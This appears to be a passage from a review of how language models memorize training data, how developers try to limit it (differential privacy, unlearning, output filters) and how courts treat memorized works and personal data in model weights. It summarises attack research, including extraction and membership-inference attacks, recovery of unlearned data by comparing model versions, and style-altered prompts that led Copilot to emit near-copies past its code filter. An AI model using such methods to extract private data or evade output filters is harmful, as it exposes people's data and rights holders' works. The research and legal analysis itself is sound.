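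Neither Hans's team nor *Positional Fragility in LLMs* found a consistent loss of benchmark performance. The main drawback is extra computation, because with *k* = 4 a developer has to process 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion.

Hans and colleagues do not guarantee that extraction will fail. Training can ignore different tokens in near-copies of a passage, so that together the copies reveal the whole passage. The stronger of two membership inference attacks still identified more than 60% of training passages at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Short secrets get less protection than long passages. With one token in four ignored at random, a five-token phone number has about a 24% chance of containing no ignored token.

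### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does come with a guarantee. It limits how much any one training record can change the outcome of training. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outcomes. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, including any one record in the training data can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection.

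In ordinary training, each step averages the weight changes computed from a batch of examples. Private training computes the change for each example separately and shrinks any that exceeds a fixed size (clipping). It then adds enough random noise to mask the contribution of any single example. The developer adds up the privacy loss over all steps to obtain ε and δ.

VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter Google model, is the largest test so far of this approach on an open model trained from scratch. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. If a model would produce a secret by chance one time in a billion, training on the record that contains it could make that output at most about 7.5 times as likely (e² ≈ 7.4, plus a small contribution from δ).

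The guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, rather than people or facts. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that occurs in many. Google's data mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. The formal guarantee offers almost no protection for widely copied text, because ε grows in proportion to the number of copies under the standard rule for groups of records. Seven copies give an ε of 14, which allows the probability of an output to increase by a factor of about 1.2 million, and δ grows as well.

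Clipping gradients and adding noise during training can help even when the privacy guarantee is weak. *The Secret Sharer* reports an exposure of 3.2 for a secret planted in a small model trained this way, with an ε of 200 million, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy. The exposure was 9.5 in a model trained without clipping or noise, using a simpler optimization method.

Google tested VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, for memorization by prompting it with 50 tokens from each of about a million passages sampled uniformly from its training data. VaultGemma completed none of them, even allowing for edits to 10% of the text. Earlier Gemma models, trained without differential privacy, all had detectable memorization. But a uniform sample contains little of the heavily repeated text for which the privacy guarantee is weakest.

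In the workshop paper *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026) tested VaultGemma on about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile. It completed 7.6% of them exactly. Gemma 2 2B, trained without differential privacy by a similar recipe, completed 10.9%, and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B completed 10.7%. Private training therefore seems to have reduced memorization by about 30%, though neither comparison model matches VaultGemma in both size and recipe. The test also had no control passages from outside the training data, so an unknown part of the 7.6% may be text that VaultGemma could have predicted without memorizing it.

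Diwan and colleagues then gave VaultGemma 200 simple prompts asking for contact details. They searched the web and matched information in two of the answers to real people. They could not check Google's training data, and they say the matches are not calibrated evidence of memorization. The prompts used common first names, which makes a chance match more likely.

The loss of capability is better documented. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2%, while the similarly sized Gemma 3 1B scored 39.8%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, VaultGemma scored 39.1% and Gemma 3 1B scored 61.0%. Google compares VaultGemma's overall usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

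Models trained with differential privacy also state more falsehoods. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues had models write encyclopedia articles and checked the individual claims (*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, 2026). About 22% of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with 26.6% for the lowest-scoring ordinary Gemma model. They also fine-tuned GPT-J on new articles about AI, and the supported share fell from 37.7% without privacy to 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The noise added during training spreads probability over more possible next tokens, so the model often gives a wrong answer when it hasn't learned the right one.

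Developers can avoid some of these drawbacks by applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning. That protects the fine-tuning data but leaves everything the model memorized earlier open to extraction.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training data from a model, for instance after someone asks a company to delete their records. Exact unlearning means retraining from scratch without the data, which is very expensive for a large model. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead, often by training the model to give the unwanted text a lower probability.

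Approximate unlearning often suppresses text without removing it. *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes models that seemed to have forgotten answers but produced them when the question was asked differently. Further fine-tuning can also bring the data back, even when the new training text is harmless and does not contain it. Researchers are still developing such attacks, including the text reconstruction attacks in *TRACE* (2026).

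The survey cites a finding that some of these tests, attacks that optimize a model's numerical input, cannot reliably audit unlearning, just as optimized prompts cannot prove memorization.

Even exact unlearning, which retrains a model without the deleted data, can leak that data if an attacker also has the old model. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, used differences between the two models to work out what had been removed. This improved extraction considerably on standard benchmarks and doubled the success rate in some cases. A developer who has released a model's weights cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, so publishing a cleaned version gives attackers a second model to compare with the first.

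### Filtering the output

An output filter checks what a model writes without changing the model. *Preview: referencing public code in GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2022) describes an option in GitHub's coding assistant, introduced in June 2022, to block suggestions of at least 150 characters that match public code, apart from differences in spacing. A year later, GitHub added an option to see the matching code and the repositories it appears in (*Introducing code referencing for GitHub Copilot*, 2023).

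According to GitHub's documentation, fewer than 1% of Copilot suggestions typically match public code. Copilot's filter for these matches searches an index of public GitHub repositories. GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so the filter can miss recent code, and the index excludes private repositories and code hosted elsewhere. Some Copilot products cannot block matches at all, according to GitHub's instructions for finding matching code.

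A more basic weakness of exact matching is that it misses near-verbatim copies. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) found that superficial style changes in the input led Copilot to reproduce well-known code in a slightly altered form that passed the filter. Copilot sometimes made small changes, such as to capitalization or spacing, without such prompting.

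Copilot's filter and training data are not public, so the team built a stricter filter for GPT-Neo. It blocks any token that would complete a ten-token sequence found at least ten times in the Pile, and the model must choose another. The filter made the output less similar to the training text at every model size, but similarity on highly repeated passages still averaged about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is identical. Often the model changed one token in ten and continued with the original text.

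An exact filter misses near-copies, and how many it misses depends on the model and on the definition of a near-copy. In Ippolito's tests of unfiltered models, counting close matches at most doubled the measured memorization. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found about 24 times as much approximate as exact memorization in Google's Gemma 3 models. A looser filter would catch more near-copies but also block more output that is original or merely conventional.

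Even a loose comparison of text can miss memorized code, because two programs can do the same thing and look quite different. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, asked models to complete functions from their training data, then ran the originals and the completions on the same inputs. They counted a function as memorized if the results agreed at least 80% of the time, the text differed substantially, and an earlier version of the model, not yet trained on that data, failed the same test. Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions qualified. The later versions may also have become better at coding in general, which could explain some of these cases. Running the code took an AI agent about two minutes per Python function, too slow for filtering suggestions as a programmer types. Asking a language model to compare the functions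 is faster, but this identified only 68% of the functional matches at a false-positive rate of 1%.

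## Does a model that has memorized a work or a person's data contain it in law?

An output filter can stop memorized text from reaching users, but it leaves the weights unchanged. This matters in copyright law because the weights might themselves be a copy of the memorized works. If they are, the developer made a copy during training, and anyone who downloads the model makes another, even if no user ever sees the text. Otherwise, no copy exists until the model produces the text in response to a prompt. Data protection law raises a similar question about whether a company that stores a model also stores the personal details the model has memorized.

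The question matters most for open-weight models, as Lemley and Cooper (2026) point out in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*. A company that keeps its model on its own servers makes a limited number of copies, whereas a developer that publishes the weights distributes a new copy with every download. US courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies, and the New York Times has asked for this in its lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Removing individual works from a model instead would require unlearning, which is unreliable.

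### When is a set of weights a copy?

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, argue that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it under US copyright law. They say a model has memorized a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Memorization happens during training, and regurgitation is a later sign of it. They take no position on whether such a copy infringes, which also depends on defenses such as fair use.

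Others hold that the user's prompt does the copying. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the Times's lawsuit by comparing ChatGPT to a toothpick, on which you can find any newspaper article if you measure from exactly the right point, convert the length to binary and translate it into English. The comparison fails because whoever chooses the point has to know the article already. Lemley and Cooper illustrate this with Microsoft Word, which can produce *Hamlet* only if someone types it in. But Llama 3.1 70B produced nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from little more than a few opening words, so the rest must have come from the weights.

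Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) raise a more technical objection in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*. They argue that extraction depends too much on prompts and prior knowledge to show what the weights contain, and compare it to reconstructing an image from a brain scan, where a separate system turns the signals into a picture. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no separate system, because the model itself generates the text. Their reply is convincing on memorization, especially where researchers have used controls to rule out the prompt as the source, but it leaves open whether the law should call the result a copy.

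Lemley and Cooper themselves doubt that US courts will always treat a model that has memorized a work as containing a copy of it. The Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object that holds a work in a form stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. Congress wrote this definition in 1976 with predictable storage in mind. A compressed photo has lost some detail, but its file produces the same image every time someone opens it. A model that picks its tokens at random may produce a memorized passage on one attempt and something else on the next. Lemley and Cooper therefore expect courts to find a copy only where the work is easy to extract.

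By this test, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of *Harry Potter*. It probably doesn't contain a copy of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, because thousands of attempts recover no significant part of the book. The hard cases are works that can be extracted only after hundreds or thousands of attempts.

Suppose a model outputs a memorized passage once in 1,000 attempts. Lemley and Cooper argue that the other 999 outputs were not stored in the model beforehand, since otherwise a single model would store more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. By the same reasoning, the model did not contain the one infringing output either. But they also give a good reason to doubt this argument. The memorized passage may have a probability of 1 in 1,000 while each of the other outputs has a probability of 1 in 100 million. If the passage is the most probable continuation, a systematic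 search for the most probable text will usually find it on the first run.

So whether a model is legally a copy depends on which extraction method counts as straightforward. A better search method could make a model a copy without changing its weights. Lemley and Cooper accept that the answer will vary with the state of research, but that is odd for a legal test of what an object contains.

The test a court chooses could make a large difference for a book like *The Da Vinci Code*. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of it, but only a small part was realistically extractable. A court that required easy extraction would treat even less of the book as contained in the model. But a copy of even a small part infringes if it takes more than a trivial amount of protected expression.

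Lemley and Cooper are predicting what courts will do, but they would prefer a law concerned only with outputs. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, similarly argues that a copy exists only when people can perceive it through normal use of the medium. US courts have generally rejected this requirement. Lemley has represented defendants in several AI copyright cases, including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, but had no clients as of July 2026.

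### European courts disagree

Two European courts ruled on the question in November 2025, a week apart, and reached opposite conclusions. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court of England and Wales held that the weights of Stable Diffusion had never contained or stored an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Getty had dropped its claim about training during the trial and argued instead that the model was itself an infringing copy that Stability had imported into the UK. The judge found that the weights do not directly store the pixel values of the training images, and that a single image has only a limited effect on them. This is less true of the heavily duplicated images that researchers had already extracted from Stable Diffusion. In December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal this part of the ruling.

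In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's model contained reproductions of song lyrics, which had also appeared in ChatGPT's output. GEMA is the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers. The ruling is under appeal. Lemley and Cooper note that the two courts considered different kinds of model and different evidence, so the decisions may conflict less than they seem to.

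The same Munich chamber extended its reasoning to music on 31 July 2026 in *GEMA v Suno*, a case about a song generator. According to the legal publisher Conventus Law, GEMA gave the generator the lyrics, title and style of six well-known songs, but nothing about their melody, harmony or rhythm. GEMA repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times and found outputs that closely resembled the original music.

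Suno replied that the lyrics had caused the resemblance, and that its model was too small to hold even 1% of the training data. The court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that lyrics affect where the stresses fall but can fit many different tunes, so the melody must have come from the model. The argument about size failed because GEMA had claimed only that the model contained six songs. One matching output per song was enough to prove memorization.

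The court also reasoned that repeating a prompt does not steer the model, because the probabilities stay the same each time. That is correct, but a coincidental match is up to 176 times as likely in 176 attempts as in one. The risk is probably still tiny for a distinctive melody, but running the same procedure on songs released after the training would have measured it.

The Munich court held that fixing a work in probability values is a reproduction "in any form" under the EU's 2001 copyright directive. It compared the model to a JPEG file, in which information is scattered, and to an MP3 file, which discards sounds that people cannot hear. The work does not have to come out the same way each time. The court therefore gave no weight to the factor that Lemley and Cooper consider most important under US law. A song that takes 176 attempts to reproduce can count as a copy in Germany, but might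 not in the United States.

Suno also relied on the EU exception for text and data mining, which permits copying lawfully accessible works for automated analysis. The court accepted that the exception can cover copies made to prepare training data, but held that it does not cover memorization, because the model then copies the work itself and not just patterns in it. The court added that if developers cannot prevent memorization, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. Lemley and Cooper doubt that anyone can eliminate memorization. If they are right and higher courts adopt this reasoning, most unlicensed training on protected works could be unlawful in Germany.

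The court also held that offering the model to the public infringed copyright, whether or not anyone retrieved the songs. This finding depended on the model having memorized the works and reproducing them in response to simple, open-ended prompts. A developer whose model reproduces works only when users push it toward a particular one could avoid direct liability. The judgment is not final.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has not yet decided whether a model's weights can be a copy. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher of news websites complains that Google used its articles to train Gemini and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November, advises the court but does not bind it. It recommends that the court decline to answer the questions about training. Nothing shows that Google trained Gemini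 on the company's articles, and the right in dispute covers only online uses of press publications, which do not include training.

The opinion nevertheless discusses training at length, including the status of the trained model, but Szpunar warns that some of these views are provisional. The part that bears directly on the dispute concerns articles that Gemini retrieves from the web while answering a question. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that chatbot answers can infringe publishers' rights if they replace an article for readers, and that scraping past a paywall can also infringe them. Retrieved text does not come from the model's weights, so the court could decide the case without ruling on memorization.

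### Fair use without evidence of copied output

No US court has decided whether weights can be a copy of a memorized work. Some early plaintiffs argued that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data, but judges generally rejected this. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* called it "nonsensical". The US Copyright Office concluded in 2025 that any work contained in model weights is a fixed copy, but Lemley and Cooper object that it cited no case law for this.

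The two best-known decisions on training, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey*, both came from federal judges in California in June 2025. Both judges found fair use, a defense that permits some copying without permission, depending on factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. In *Bartz*, the judge assumed that the trained models retained compressed copies of the authors' books. But the authors did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies, and the judge remarked that they "would have a different case" if it had. In *Kadrey*, the evidence showed that Meta's Llama models would produce no more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book, even with prompts designed to elicit the text.

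Those findings apply only to the books and models in each case. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly a third of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another plaintiff in *Kadrey*, though that doesn't mean anyone could extract that much of it. Authors whose books are easy to extract could bring the kind of case that the *Bartz* judge treated as different.

The Munich court treated *GEMA v Suno* as such a case. It applied US law to Suno's training in the United States and rejected fair use, partly because the songs had reappeared in the output, unlike the books in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. Suno had also bypassed a technical barrier against downloading from YouTube, which the court counted as bad faith. The court did not decide whether model weights are copies under US law, and its reading of that law does not bind American judges.

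Even if a US court found a copy in the weights, the developer might have a defense. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a court could treat a copy as too trivial to infringe if safeguards make it practically inaccessible, although this would extend existing doctrine. They also think that many of the arguments that training is fair use also apply to a memorized copy that never reaches users. However, developers sell access to the model but usually not to the training data, and this difference could count against them.

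*How courts should treat AI models memorization of some content* (2025), a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, which tracks AI lawsuits, proposes requiring plaintiffs to prove memorization of specific works by showing an infringing output. GEMA did this in both Munich cases. The rule would exclude claims based only on probabilities calculated from the weights, even where those probabilities are good scientific evidence of memorization.

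### Twenty-four reproductions in 20 million conversations

Copied output is central to the New York Times's dispute with OpenAI. Cooper and Grimmelmann describe how the newspaper's December 2023 complaint included articles that GPT-4 had continued for hundreds of words with only scattered changes. The prompts were passages from the original articles, from one sentence to several paragraphs long. OpenAI responded that such prompting was misuse and not typical of its users.

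On 23 October 2026, OpenAI filed a brief opposing a motion by the Times and other news publishers. OpenAI said its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or about one per 830,000, and that the publishers' experts had found similarly low rates (summarized in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). The motion doesn't depend on how often ChatGPT regurgitates articles, because it asks the court to rule on training alone. The court has not ruled on the motion.

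The complaint and the brief measure different things. OpenAI's expert counted reproductions as a share of all conversations, whereas an extraction test counts recovered passages as a share of the passages tested. A model could reproduce a newspaper's whole archive on request and still have a rate near zero in ordinary use, because few people ask a chatbot to recite a news article. Chat training and filters lower the rate further. A count of verbatim matches can also miss near-verbatim copies like those in the complaint.

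The low rate is still relevant to fair use, because it suggests that few people use ChatGPT to read copied articles in place of the originals. But it is weak evidence about whether the weights contain a copy. Even at this rate, a billion conversations would include about 1,200 verbatim reproductions.

### Personal data in the weights

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to information about people who can be identified. If a model's weights contain such information, a company that stores or shares the model is processing personal data. The company needs a legal basis for this, and people may be able to demand that it correct or erase their details in the model itself. If the weights contain no personal data, these rights apply only to the training data and the model's inputs and outputs.

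Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that language models do not contain personal data. Its main argument was that a model stores only fragments of words and mathematical relationships between them, none of which identifies anyone. It added that extracting personal data from a model may take disproportionate effort. The main argument is weak for memorized text. A single token identifies nobody, but if the weights make a particular phone number highly probable after a particular name, they encode the link between the two. Whether extraction takes disproportionate effort may depend on the model.

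The European Data Protection Board, which consists mainly of the EU's national privacy authorities, adopted a case-by-case test in its Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024. The board considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and an insignificant likelihood that queries would produce such data, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

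This test is close to the technical idea of extractable memorization, because both depend on what people can realistically recover. The version of ChatGPT that Nasr and colleagues attacked in 2023 would probably have failed it, since outsiders could cheaply recover personal information from the model. Measurements of discoverable memorization are weaker evidence of whether a model would pass.

The board's threshold is also much lower than the one Lemley and Cooper expect in copyright law. A passage that appears once in 1,000 attempts might not count as a copy of a book, but if a private phone number appears that often, the risk is hard to call insignificant, because an attacker can automate the attempts.

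If a developer trains a model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, the unlawful training may affect whether others can lawfully use it. According to the board, the GDPR does not apply to the later operation of a truly anonymous model, even if it was trained unlawfully, but it does apply to any new personal data that users enter.

EU law has since moved toward judging whether data is personal from the position of whoever holds it. In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice held that data with names replaced by codes can be personal for one organization but not for another that cannot identify the people concerned. Two months later, the European Commission proposed adding a similar rule to the GDPR. Such a rule would do little to help a developer whose model reproduces a name together with an address, because anyone who reads the output can identify the person.
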